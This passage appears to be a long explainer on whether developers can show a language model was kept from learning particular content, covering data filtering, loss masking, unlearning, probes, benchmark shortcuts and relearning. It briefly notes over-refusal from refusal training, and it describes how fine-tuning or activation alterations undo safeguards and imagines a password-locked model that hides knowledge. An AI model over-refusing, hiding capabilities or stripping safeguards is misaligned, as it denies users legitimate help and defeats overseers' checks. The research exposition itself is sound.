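# Can it be shown that a language model was prevented from learning particular content?

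## How a language model learns, and where a restriction can be placed

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Developers train these models to predict the next word across very large collections of text, and most of their abilities in language, arithmetic, law or chemistry come from that training. Some of these abilities are unwelcome. The virology that helps a laboratory design a vaccine overlaps with what could help someone make a pathogen, so developers have looked for ways to keep chosen subjects out of a model. Occasionally someone makes the stronger claim that a model cannot learn the subject at all.

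A developer might announce that its model "cannot learn medicine". Medicine would then be the *target content*, meaning the facts, skills or subject that the developer wants to keep out. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medicine out of their models while leaving biology in. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous abilities because they could not afford to train models large enough to show such abilities measurably. What the developer's claim could mean, and whether anyone could check it, depends on where the restriction is placed in the making or running of the model.

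### From text to weights

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations, and its *weights* are the adjustable numbers used in them. A modest-sized language model has several billion weights. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers, computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. The intermediate numbers, called *activations*, exist only while the network processes a text, whereas the weights change only when the model is trained.

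*Pretraining* is the first and longest stage of training. It needs no human labels, because the right answer at each position is the next token in the text. The corpora are enormous. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes two open collections. Dolma has three trillion tokens, and The Pile has 825 gigabytes of text, including articles from the biomedical database PubMed. Unless the developer takes precautions, the model will therefore learn a good deal of medicine.

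Training needs a measure of how wrong a prediction was, and that measure is the loss. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Suppose the text reads "Insulin lowers blood sugar", and after the first three words the model gives "sugar" a probability of 0.2. The loss at that point is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. At a probability of 0.9 it would be about 0.11. For a stretch of text with T predictions, the training program takes the average:

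L(w) = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁ … xₜ ; w)

Here the x's are the tokens and w stands for all the weights together. The program then changes the weights by a rule called gradient descent, which Konkuk University's *Lab2-2. Logistic Regression via Gradient Descent* describes as the core of nearly all modern machine-learning optimisation:

w′ = w − η · ∇L(w)

The gradient, ∇L(w), contains one number for each weight, showing how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The minus sign means that each weight is moved in the opposite direction, which lowers the loss. The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and w′ is the new set of weights. After one such *gradient update* on the insulin sentence, the model might give "sugar" a probability of 0.21 instead of 0.2. The program then repeats the step on new batches of text a very large number of times. Jurafsky and Martin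 write that training "adjusts all the weights of the network". The insulin sentence slightly shifts a great many weights that millions of other sentences also shift, and the process keeps no separate record of it.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. In its basic form, it uses the same loss and update as the earlier training, and only the text differs. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, usually with a later stage that rewards the answers people prefer. They also use it to add specialist knowledge, and Jurafsky and Martin give legal and medical text as typical cases.

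When people use the model, its weights normally stay fixed. It answers from its *context*, the text it is currently processing, which includes the user's question and anything the user has pasted in. Jurafsky and Martin stress that a prompt changes only the context and the activations, not the weights, yet a model can learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt. If the developer's sentence "cannot learn medicine" is about weights in ordinary use, it is true of every model on the market, since none of them changes its weights while answering a question. Yet a user can paste a chapter of a pharmacology textbook into the context, and the model may answer questions from it.

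### Why the learning rule has no place for "do not learn medicine"

Programmers call a restriction *hard-coded* when it is written into the program as an explicit rule rather than learned in training. The computer applies the rule the same way each time. A cash machine that rejects any withdrawal above a fixed limit has a hard-coded restriction. People who hear that a model "cannot learn medicine" may well picture a similar rule in the training program that forbids the subject.

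Engineers hard-code the gradient update, and it runs identically on every batch, but it contains no term for subject matter. Each token contributes to the average loss with the same factor of 1/T, whatever the text is about. Rathi and Radford describe the result when they write that large-scale pretraining gives models capabilities "essentially indiscriminately".

An engineer can add the missing term. Put a number mₜ in front of each token's loss, 0 if the token is medical and 1 if it is not:

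L(w) = −(1/T) · Σₜ mₜ · log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁ … xₜ ; w)

Medical tokens now contribute nothing to the gradient as prediction targets. Rathi and Radford did essentially this in one of their experiments, under the name of loss masking. The medical words were still in the context when the model predicted the words after them, so in a second version the researchers also replaced the medical words with a placeholder. Both versions require a way to identify medical tokens, which the update rule does not provide. The researchers used a classifier, a second, smaller model that had learned to recognise medical text from examples.

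One could instead try to lock the weights where medical knowledge would be stored. That requires knowing which weights those are, and individual facts do not seem to be stored in single weights. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) collects estimates of how much a language model can store. Allen-Zhu and Li put it at about 2 bits per weight, and Morris and colleagues at about 3.6. Picking out the city where a company has its headquarters from a thousand candidates takes about ten bits. These storage estimates are averages over whole networks and do not measure what any particular weight does, but they make it unlikely that a single weight holds such a fact.

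Experiments on trained models support this. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested two models on 2,000 prompts each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They replaced the activations at the person's name with those for somebody else, layer by layer, to find which layers the correct answer needed. Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them. For about 80 percent of the facts, the researchers also found a second set of layers that would work instead. They call the common view that facts sit in specific layers "simplistic and misleading", though they concede that they do not know whether the models use the second set in normal operation.

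The components a model uses to recall a fact can also depend on the form of the question. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) searched for the components a model needs to answer one question about one fact in one format, such as multiple choice or fill-in-the-blank. In a test on countries' official languages, switching those components off cut accuracy in the targeted format by 29 to 89 percent. Accuracy fell by at most 8 percent on the same fact in other formats and on other facts in the same format. Even a successful search for where a model keeps a fact may therefore find only the components used for one question format.

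There is also good evidence that knowledge about a particular person or place can be more localized than the layer experiments suggest. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) identified single neurons tied to many well-known people and places in the model Qwen2.5-7B. Reversing and amplifying the activation of one such neuron lowered the model's recall of facts about Barack Obama from 1.0 to 0.12 on the paper's scale, while recall about Donald Trump barely changed. The effect held for 131 of the 200 popular entities tested, and it was weaker in the six other models.

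This finding still does not give the developer a weight to lock. A neuron here is a pair of vectors comprising thousands of weights, and it gives access to many facts about Obama without storing any one of them. More importantly, the researchers found it by running prompts about Obama through the finished model. Before training, there was no Obama neuron, and nobody could have predicted which neuron it would be. Medicine is also a large subject rather than a single entity, and it overlaps with chemistry, law, sport and cookery.

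### Where explicit rules do exist

Developers can still place explicit rules at several points around the learning rule. Before training, they can run a blocklist over the data and drop text that contains certain words. C4, a web corpus of 156 billion tokens, was filtered this way for offensive language. During training, they can mask weight updates, and loss masking is one way to do this. In another, described in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave each restricted subject its own removable module and let the label on a text determine which weights that text could change. This assigns the subject a location in advance, instead of searching for one afterwards. Once the model is running, a string check can block any answer that contains the word "insulin". Developers can also withhold a tool. If the surrounding program gives the model no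 way to query a medical database, the model cannot query it, whatever it writes.

All of these rules can run exactly as written, but their effect on what the model can do has to be measured. A blocklist of drug names and diseases will pass a novel in which a nurse dresses a wound, and a check for "insulin" will pass "the hormone that lowers blood sugar". In *Position*, a paper on how to impose hard limits on what models can do, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue that restrictions on data and on learning give no deterministic guarantee, because learning is itself probabilistic. They accept that rules in the surrounding system sometimes can, and their main example is tool access, such as whether a model may operate a bank account. Withholding the database is the medical equivalent, but it guarantees only that one route to medical text is closed and does not affect whatever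 the weights already hold.

Refusal training looks similar from the outside but works differently. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples in which a medical question is followed by a polite refusal, and the gradient update makes refusals more probable after similar questions. The model acquires a tendency to refuse rather than an explicit rule such as "if medical, refuse". The developer hopes this tendency will extend to questions absent from the examples, but it may also extend to harmless ones, and Siddiqui and colleagues cite over-refusal as a known side effect. Refusal training also does not target the stored content. In *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, Anthropic concedes that its own refusal training and its screening of inputs and outputs leave the knowledge in the underlying model unchanged.

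Two common restrictions combine a written rule with trained behavior. The first is the system prompt, a block of instructions that the developer places in the context ahead of the user's text. Jurafsky and Martin quote one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 that runs to 1,700 words and includes a sentence saying that Claude does not provide information that could be used to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A person wrote that sentence and the program inserts it every time, so it can look hard-coded, but whether the model complies depends entirely on its training. The second is a classifier with a cut-off, such as a program that blocks any answer that a trained classifier scores above 0.5 for medical content. The cut-off is hard-coded but the score is learned, so the rule is no more reliable than the classifier.

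Siddiqui and colleagues sort restrictions into data-based, learning-based and system-based controls. The table splits their learning-based group in two because a mask on updates acts before the model has learned the target content, while refusal training usually acts after.

| Point of intervention | Group in Siddiqui and colleagues | What it acts on | Written rule or trained tendency | Who can inspect it |
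|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Data-based | The training corpus, before any weight changes | Written rule for a blocklist; mixed where a trained classifier picks the text | The developer; anyone, if the corpus is public |
| Weight updates | Learning-based | The change that each text makes to the weights | Written rule for the mask or routing; the labels it relies on may come from a trained classifier | The developer, through training code and logs; outsiders see at most saved intermediate versions |
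| Trained model | Learning-based | The weights after pretraining | Trained tendency, as in refusal training | The developer; anyone, if the weights are public |
| Running system | System-based | Inputs, outputs and access to tools | Written rule for a string check or withheld tool; mixed for a classifier with a cut-off | Whoever operates the system; users see only its responses |

A single product may use all four. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that if one fails, another may still work. A claim that a model "cannot learn medicine" could therefore refer to any row of the table or to several, and the first question for the developer is which of them the claim covers.

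The last column differs greatly between models. Elhelo and colleagues could follow individual facts through 105 saved versions of the model OLMo 3 because its makers publish them. Even such a series shows only the results of the updates. To check the rule that governed them, an inspector would need the training code and some assurance that the developer actually ran it. With an *open-weight model*, one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, outsiders can examine the trained network directly. They can also run it without the string check, the classifier or the system prompt, or fine-tune it on medical text. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that controlling the training data is the most robust defence for such models. A developer that offers its model only through a website keeps its runtime restrictions in place, but the public can then test only the responses and must rely on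 what the developer chooses to disclose for the other three rows.

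## What it means for a model to know, represent or be able to learn something

Knowing where a developer applied a restriction is not enough to show what the restriction achieved. The claim that a model "cannot learn medicine" could be about its training corpus, its weights, its answers, its future training, or its activations while it reads, and different evidence would refute the claim in each case.

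| Claim | What it means for medicine | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | The training data contained no medical text | A medical article in the corpus |
| Absence | The trained weights do not hold medical knowledge | Any method that gets medical answers out of the weights alone |
| Silence | The model does not produce medical content, whether or not it holds any | A medical answer |
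| Resistance | Nobody can teach the model medicine for less than a stated cost | Someone who does it for less |
| Non-representation | No state of the model encodes medical content, even while it reads a medical text | Activations that vary with the medical content of the text |

The word "cannot" suggests resistance, but removing medical text from the corpus directly achieves at most exclusion, and someone who tries the model on a website can observe only silence. These claims tend to go together for people, since someone who never studied medicine usually knows little of it and gives few medical answers, but for a language model one can be true without the others.

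### Why one claim does not establish another

A model trained without any medical texts can still learn some medicine, so excluding content from the training data does not show that the model lacks it. For example, a biology textbook explains that the pancreas releases insulin and that insulin lowers blood sugar. From this, a model could infer that a person whose pancreas stops making insulin will have high blood sugar. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) calls such content latent information because the training data never literally contained it.

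A low test score also doesn't show that a model had no training on a subject, since a model can evidently be trained on a fair amount of medical text and still do poorly on medical tests. In early experiments, Rathi and Radford found that even their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, scored poorly on these tests after training on an ordinary web corpus. They switched to a more educational selection of web pages so that there would be some medical ability to remove.

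If a model never states a fact, that is weak evidence that it doesn't know the fact. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open-weight models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or who married whom, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They also trained a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations, to judge whether an answer was correct. For 9 percent of the questions, the model never produced the right answer, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one. Nobody had tried to restrict these models. Developers who do restrict a model may aim only to suppress its output. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, describes this as a pragmatic alternative to erasure, which it considers hard to guarantee.

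A model that has not learned particular content can still answer questions about it if the answers are in its context. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on data from which they had removed text about dangerous biology. The models still did well on questions about it when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

Resistance must be shown separately from exclusion, absence and silence. When a leaflet for a new drug is published after a model's training has ended, the training data does not contain the leaflet, the weights do not hold its dosage table, and the model cannot recite it. All three conditions hold, but anyone with the weights could fine-tune the model on the leaflet in an afternoon. Refusal training protects no better against fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently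 undo the existing safeguards that developers add after pretraining.

A model could also be resistant without satisfying the other claims. A network with only a few million weights would very probably fail a medical exam however much medical text its developer trained it on, so its resistance would not be evidence of exclusion. A model could also be resistant without absence, though the example is more contrived. A developer might train a model to answer medical questions only after a secret password, and to resist fine-tuning by anyone who lacks it. Attempts to teach the model medicine would appear to fail even though its weights already contained medical knowledge.

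### Why non-representation may be incoherent

Non-representation is the strongest of the claims because it covers what happens while the model processes text as well as what the weights hold. For example, one nursing note might begin "Her blood sugar is low, so the nurse gives her", and another might be identical except for "high" in place of "low". A competent model will favour something like "juice" after the first note and "insulin" after the second. The network computes its prediction only from its activations, so if these were identical for both notes, the predictions would be too.

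Information theory states the point generally. Let C be the medical content of a text, H the model's activations after reading it, and Y the output it computes from them. Then

I(C; Y) ≤ I(C; H)

where I(C; Y) is the amount that an observer could learn about C by seeing Y. The output cannot carry more information about the text than the activations did. Complete non-representation would make the right-hand side zero, which forces the left-hand side to zero as well. Such a model would continue a note about a stroke exactly as it continues a note about a broken wrist. It could not copy a drug's name from one line to the next, and it could not recognise a medical question in order to refuse it.

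The inequality allows the opposite case, in which the activations carry plenty of information and the output carries almost none. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues that existing unlearning methods produce this result. According to its analysis, changing the stage that turns activations into words can reduce the information in the output to almost zero, but it cannot reduce the information encoded in the earlier layers.

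Data filtering does not stop a model from representing the filtered content either. Rathi and Radford fitted probes to models trained on data with medical content filtered out. The probes distinguished medical words from non-medical ones almost as well as probes on an unfiltered model, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Probes on the filtered models did have trouble separating neurology from infectious disease, so some information was lost. Rathi and Radford suspect that these models mainly distinguish words they have trained on from words they have not, which would still be a crude encoding of medicine.

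A developer could make the weaker claim that the model encodes the words but not their medical meaning. For example, it might process "metformin" and encode nothing about diabetes unless the text mentions diabetes. This claim is coherent, but it concerns what the weights add to the text, so it is equivalent to saying that medical knowledge is absent from the weights. Alternatively, the developer could replace every medical word with a placeholder before the text reaches the network. The network would then have nothing medical to encode, but only while that runtime filter was in place.

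### Facts, concepts and skills

How far anyone can test these claims depends on the kind of content. A fact can be written as a subject, a relation and an object (metformin, treats, type 2 diabetes), the form Gekhman and colleagues use. An examiner can list such facts and ask the model about each one, although no list of medical facts would be complete.

A concept such as infection or dose is harder to test for, because no single sentence states it. An examiner has to infer from many answers whether the model has it. The same concept can also appear in more than one subject. Computer security deals with viruses and infections too, so a model could learn a good deal about contagion from articles on malware.

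Skills, such as working out a diagnosis from a list of symptoms, involve knowing how to do something. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from knowing that a statement is true, and the philosophical definitions it reviews apply only to the second kind of knowledge. An examiner can test a skill by setting tasks, but cannot list everything the skill involves.

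*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* groups abstractions and skills together as higher-order concepts, which combine information in the data with information that was not in it. It places these concepts on a spectrum of complexity, where the deduction about insulin would be at the simple end and clinical diagnosis near the complex end. This makes a claim to have removed "medicine" much harder to check than a claim to have removed 500 named facts. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this difficulty in their own method. They wanted to remove medical capabilities but used a classifier for medical knowledge, and they expect that some text improves a capability without containing any knowledge that a classifier would detect.

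O'Brien and colleagues also distinguish knowledge from *propensities*, which are tendencies such as producing toxic language. They speculate that filtering works for precise knowledge because such knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model can show a propensity without precise knowledge. A tendency to give medical advice, even bad advice, would be a propensity in this sense, and a model could have it despite having learned almost no medical facts.

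### Scoring a model's answers

The traditional test of whether a model knows a fact is a fill-in-the-blank sentence, or *cloze* test, such as "The capital of Germany is __". Fierro and colleagues point out that the result can depend on the phrasing, since a model may complete that sentence with "Berlin" but complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called __" with "Hamburg". They compare this practice with five definitions of knowledge from philosophy. Under a demanding definition, a model knows a statement only if the statement is true and the model accepts everything that follows from it and nothing that contradicts it. When they surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists, the two groups preferred different definitions.

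It is hardest to show that a model lacks knowledge under the loosest definition of "know". Under a strict definition that requires consistent answers, a single inconsistency would mean that a model does not "know" that insulin lowers blood sugar, even if it answered most questions about insulin correctly. A developer who claims that a model has no knowledge of medicine ought therefore to show that it fails medical questions in every reasonable phrasing.

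Researchers can look at the probability the model gives to each candidate answer instead of relying on a single answer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. A common correction is to average the log probabilities over the answer's tokens, as the training loss does.

Gekhman and colleagues go a step further and define knowledge of a question as a fraction:

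K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) ÷ (all correct–incorrect pairs)

Suppose the question is which organ makes insulin. "Pancreas" and "the pancreas" are correct, while "liver", "kidney" and "spleen" are wrong, which gives six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. If the model scores "liver" above "the pancreas" but ranks the other five pairs correctly, K is 5/6, or about 0.83, which is below the 1 that counts as perfect knowledge.

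The scores can come from the output probabilities or from a probe on the activations. Across the three models, the probe found on average 40 percent more knowledge than the best output-based method, ranging from 14 percent more for Llama to 57 percent more for Gemma. The researchers trained the probe on other questions, so it could not have memorised the answers. The result shows that the activations carry the information, but not that the model can use it. A developer who reports only output-based scores may therefore understate what the weights hold.

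### A public benchmark and its shortcuts

Most tests of dangerous knowledge are multiple choice, so they can be scored automatically and compared with the score expected from guessing. The standard public test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). It has 3,668 four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Publishing questions on actual weapon-making would be hazardous, so the test covers knowledge that leads up to, is closely related to or forms part of hazardous knowledge.

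Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker. They do not treat a high score as proof of danger, because the model may be unable to combine its facts into a working procedure. But the models in *Inside-Out* held answers they never produced, so a low score is weaker evidence of missing knowledge than it appears.

Test-taking tricks can also inflate scores. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biology questions, known as WMDP-Bio, where chance is 25 percent. Three other models scored between 50 and 55 percent when given only the answer options, without the questions. All three answered the same 405 questions correctly, so the researchers dropped those and kept the remaining 868 as a "robust" subset. For a second subset, they removed from the full set 197 questions that make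 sense only alongside their options, such as those with "all of the above" as a choice. They scored the remaining 1,076 in cloze style, by comparing the length-corrected probability of each answer.

| Model | All WMDP-Bio questions | 405 guessable questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strongly filtered | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weakly filtered | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

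Even the robust subset probably contains shortcuts, because a question stayed in unless all three guessing models got it right. The published scores imply that the best guesser, Llama 3.3 70B, would get about 291 of the 868 questions (34 percent) right without reading them. The filtered models scored about the same when they could read the questions. The comparison is rough, because Llama is ten times their size and may be better at guessing, but a score nine points above chance on this subset need not reflect any knowledge of biology. On the cloze subset, where a model cannot compare the options, the filtered models scored at chance.

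A model can also score low just because it is unfamiliar with exam questions. O'Brien and colleagues tested for this by training the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on about 99,000 more multiple-choice documents. Both gained roughly two points on the robust subset and the gap between them remained, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain it.

### Reference models and relearning cost

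A model trained without any medical text would still get some medical questions right from biology and common sense, so chance is not quite the right standard of comparison for a subject like medicine. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) argues that the proper standard for unlearning is a *reference model*, trained in the same way and on the same data except for the target content. The reference model may still give some probability to medical answers, because traces of the information can remain in the rest of the data.

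A restricted model that beats the reference on medical questions has presumably kept some medical knowledge. A score far below the reference is also suspicious. A model that picks the right answer from four options only 5 percent of the time must have some way of recognising that answer to avoid it.

Reference models are expensive because each one requires a full training run. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a $476,000 computing contract, and their models had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by commercial standards. With data filtering, the filtered model is itself an attempt at the reference model, so researchers usually compare it with an unfiltered model. This comparison shows how much the filter removed but not how much it missed.

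*Relearning cost* is the amount of training text or computing needed to bring a restricted model up to a stated level on the target content. It can reveal differences that don't show up in ordinary scores. Rathi and Radford compared their filtered models with one that had learned medicine and then been put through RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles the activations medical text produces. Before any fine-tuning, the RMU model was the worst at predicting medical text. But at the largest model size, it needed only a thirteenth as much text as the most thoroughly filtered model to match the unfiltered one, probably because RMU had left much of the medicine in the weights.

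Fine-tuning can also teach a model new things, so a higher score afterward does not by itself prove that the model already had the knowledge. One remedy is to fine-tune on half of a list of unrelated facts and test on the other half. The fine-tuning text contains no information about the second half, so a large improvement there suggests that the model already knew those facts. This works less well for skills, because a model can learn from some cases how to handle others.

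A claim that a model resists relearning is a claim about how much it takes to teach the model the missing content, so the developer has to state what level of performance was reached and what resources were used. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 305 million tokens of biology text, which took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They regard that amount of computing as modest and expect good training text to be the main obstacle for an attacker, since collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. That obstacle hardly exists for medicine, because anyone can download PubMed articles. Any such estimate also depends on which attacks were tried. O'Brien and colleagues think it likely that other attacks would work better on their models than their own did, so a failed attempt to teach a model medicine on a given budget does not show that nobody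 could do it on a smaller one.

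## Removing content from the training data

A developer that wants to keep medicine out of a model can delete the medical text before training starts. The model then has no medical passages to learn from, so nothing has to be removed from its weights afterwards. The size of the corpus makes this difficult. O'Brien and colleagues drew most of their training text from about 410 million web documents, too many for people to read, so they had to use a program to select which ones to delete.

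### From a word list to a filtered corpus

O'Brien and colleagues targeted the biology that the WMDP-Bio benchmark tests. They had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, read 15,231 of the 24,453 scientific papers on the subject that had been collected for the benchmark. The model extracted technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary writing, then checked each term again for relevance. The researchers also dropped terms that were common in general biology papers, which left a blocklist of 6,178 terms.

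A program then compared every document with the list. Documents with fewer than two listed terms, about 92 percent of the corpus, went directly into the training set. This step takes little compute because it only looks up strings, but it is crude, since a harmless immunology lecture can easily contain two of the terms.

In the second step, a classifier assessed the flagged documents by their content. The researchers built it by fine-tuning a small language model, ModernBERT-Large, on 198,184 labelled documents. Nearly all their expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so they used another model to rewrite these as news stories, lectures and exams, which are also found on the web. The classifier estimated the probability that each passage was target content, and the filter deleted the whole document if any passage scored above 0.0105, or just over 1 percent. With a cut-off of 0.5,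 the same two steps removed only 0.94 percent of the main corpus.

The models had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, with more science and more instructions in the final stage, which covered the last 50 billion. The researchers tried several combinations of the two filtering steps. Their "strong" filter deleted every document that the blocklist flagged, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42 percent of documents in the main stage and 9.36 percent in the final stage. Their "weak" filter did the same in the main stage but added the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96 percent.

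The version that used both steps throughout took the most computation, but it added only 0.83 percent to the amount needed to train one model. It ran for about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors. A medical filter could be built the same way, with PubMed articles as the examples and names of drugs and diseases on the list.

### What a filter misses

Suppose that 0.1 percent of a 550-billion-token corpus is medical and that a filter catches 99 percent of it. If N is the size of the corpus, p the medical share and r the fraction caught (the filter's *recall*), the medical text left over is

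N · p · (1 − r) = 550 billion × 0.001 × 0.01 = 5.5 million tokens

The filter removed most of the 550 million medical tokens in the corpus, but the remaining 5.5 million are roughly four million words, or about forty books of 100,000 words each. The claim that medical text was excluded is therefore false. The developer could say instead that it removed an estimated 99 percent of that text.

Such an estimate is only as good as the documents used to test the filter. The blocklist in O'Brien and colleagues' pipeline had a recall of 98.0 percent on one labelled test set and 98.2 percent on another that included ordinary web pages. At 98 percent recall, the filter in the example would leave 11 million medical tokens. The missed documents are unlikely to be a random sample. A blocklist that requires two technical terms will work best on text that resembles the papers its terms came from. It would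 miss a forum post about feeling shaky after skipping lunch and taking the usual dose of metformin if "metformin" were the only listed word.

The remaining medical text would also be hard to find with spot checks. After filtering, about one token in 100,000 would be medical. If documents were of similar length and each was either wholly medical or not medical, an inspector who read 10,000 random documents would have about a 90 percent chance of finding no medical text. The inspector would need to read about 300,000 documents to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that was medical.

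A model might learn very little from a few million leftover tokens scattered through 550 billion. But Rathi and Radford warn that models which learn efficiently might pick up a capability from a few mislabelled examples. They also found that a developer can partly make up for a poor classifier by lowering its cut-off so that it removes more text of every kind, at least when the model has enough pretraining compute.

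### What the filtered models knew

The table shows the cloze scores of O'Brien and colleagues' models alongside two measures of general knowledge. Guessing gives a cloze score of 25 percent. One measure of general knowledge is MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and the other is an average that combines MMLU with three tests of common sense and reading.

| Filter in the main stage | Filter in the final stage | Target biology, cloze | MMLU | General average |
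|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 25.74% | 43.91% | 57.37% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 25.19% | 43.16% | 56.22% |

Filtering seems to have done little or no harm to general ability on these tests. Two of the filtered models scored higher on general knowledge, but this is probably not a real benefit of filtering. Nearly all of the largest gain, from 56.05 to 57.88 percent, came from a single test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The models were also fairly weak. The researchers stopped adding training once the unfiltered model reached 50 percent on the full multiple-choice test, and they say their models are not competitive with other open models of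 similar size.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) reported a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, then trained models from scratch on what was left. On a test of harmful capabilities, accuracy above the random baseline fell by 33 percent, while useful capabilities held up. For example, if guessing would score 25 percent and the unfiltered model scored 55 percent, the filtered model would score 45 percent. Two thirds of the original margin over guessing would remain, so this result does not support a claim that the harmful knowledge was absent.

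### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter keeps or deletes whole documents. If an article on the history of cycling contains one paragraph about what the hormone EPO does to the blood, the filter must either leave that medical content in the training data or remove the cycling history along with it. Rathi and Radford avoided this choice by filtering individual tokens, using the loss masking and placeholder methods described earlier.

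Rathi and Radford had reason to think that short passages matter. When OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English web pages, a few of the pages contained stray French sentences, and the model picked up some basic French from them. To test this, Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million weights on versions of the same corpus filtered either by token or by document, removing between 3 and 50 percent of tokens. At the same loss on medical text, the token-filtered models consistently had a lower loss on biology text. Token filtering therefore removed as much medical knowledge while preserving more knowledge of biology.

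The best-known number from this work is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" for the largest model. It compares two amounts of pretraining:

slowdown = C / C₀(ℓ)

C is the compute used to train the filtered model, ℓ is that model's loss on medical text, and C₀(ℓ) is the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. A slowdown of 7,000 means that the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. It does not mean that teaching the filtered model medicine would take 7,000 times as much work. For document filtering, the slowdown was about 30.

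The ratio is so large partly because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If every tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by 10 percent, a 7,000-fold slowdown would correspond to a loss about 50 percent higher. Rathi and Radford probably also relied on some extrapolation. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, and with their training schedule, compute should grow roughly with the square of the number of weights. The largest model would then have used only about 870 times as much compute as the smallest, which is too narrow a range to measure a 7,000-fold slowdown unless they also trained smaller unfiltered models.

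Other tests gave similar results without this complication. The largest token-filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Claude Sonnet 4 judged their free-form answers to common health questions correct a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. Document filtering had a smaller effect on these answers.

The slowdown also grew with model size for both kinds of filtering. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens because larger models get better at medicine only if they have enough medical text to learn from. This is encouraging for developers of large models, but 1.8 billion weights is small, and the trend may not continue unchanged in commercial systems hundreds of times that size.

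Rathi and Radford found that, after training to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered models generalised the refusal better than the unfiltered model did. One might have expected the reverse, since a model never trained on medical content could have trouble recognising a medical question in order to refuse it.

### Fine-tuning a filtered model

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of biology text for up to 10,000 steps. The text was well chosen for this because it came from the collection of papers behind the WMDP benchmark, including some used to write the benchmark's questions. The filtered models still resisted the attack for more than ten times as long as models protected only by the best methods applied after pretraining.

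Filtering the training data also withstood harmless fine-tuning better than circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles the activations produced by harmful text. Many companies fine-tune open models on their own documents with no intention of removing a safeguard. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text, the filtered models' scores on the target biology did not change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working.

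The filtered models lost their lead under one attack, in which the researchers altered the models' activations directly at five points in the network. They adjusted the alterations until a model did well on 32 practice questions. This raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions surprisingly far, and a model with circuit breaking and further adversarial training resisted the attack better. The attack did not succeed on the cloze-style questions. The researchers suspect that the alterations brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. That seems plausible, since recovered biology knowledge should have helped in both formats, but the experiment does not prove it. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made this attack less effective.

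The University of Oxford's press release, *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* (2025), was worded more strongly than the paper. Its headline suggests that the problem has been solved, but the text says only that the models "resist subsequent malicious updates". O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to do 100 steps of fine-tuning could do thousands more at little extra cost.

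### Training against the removed text

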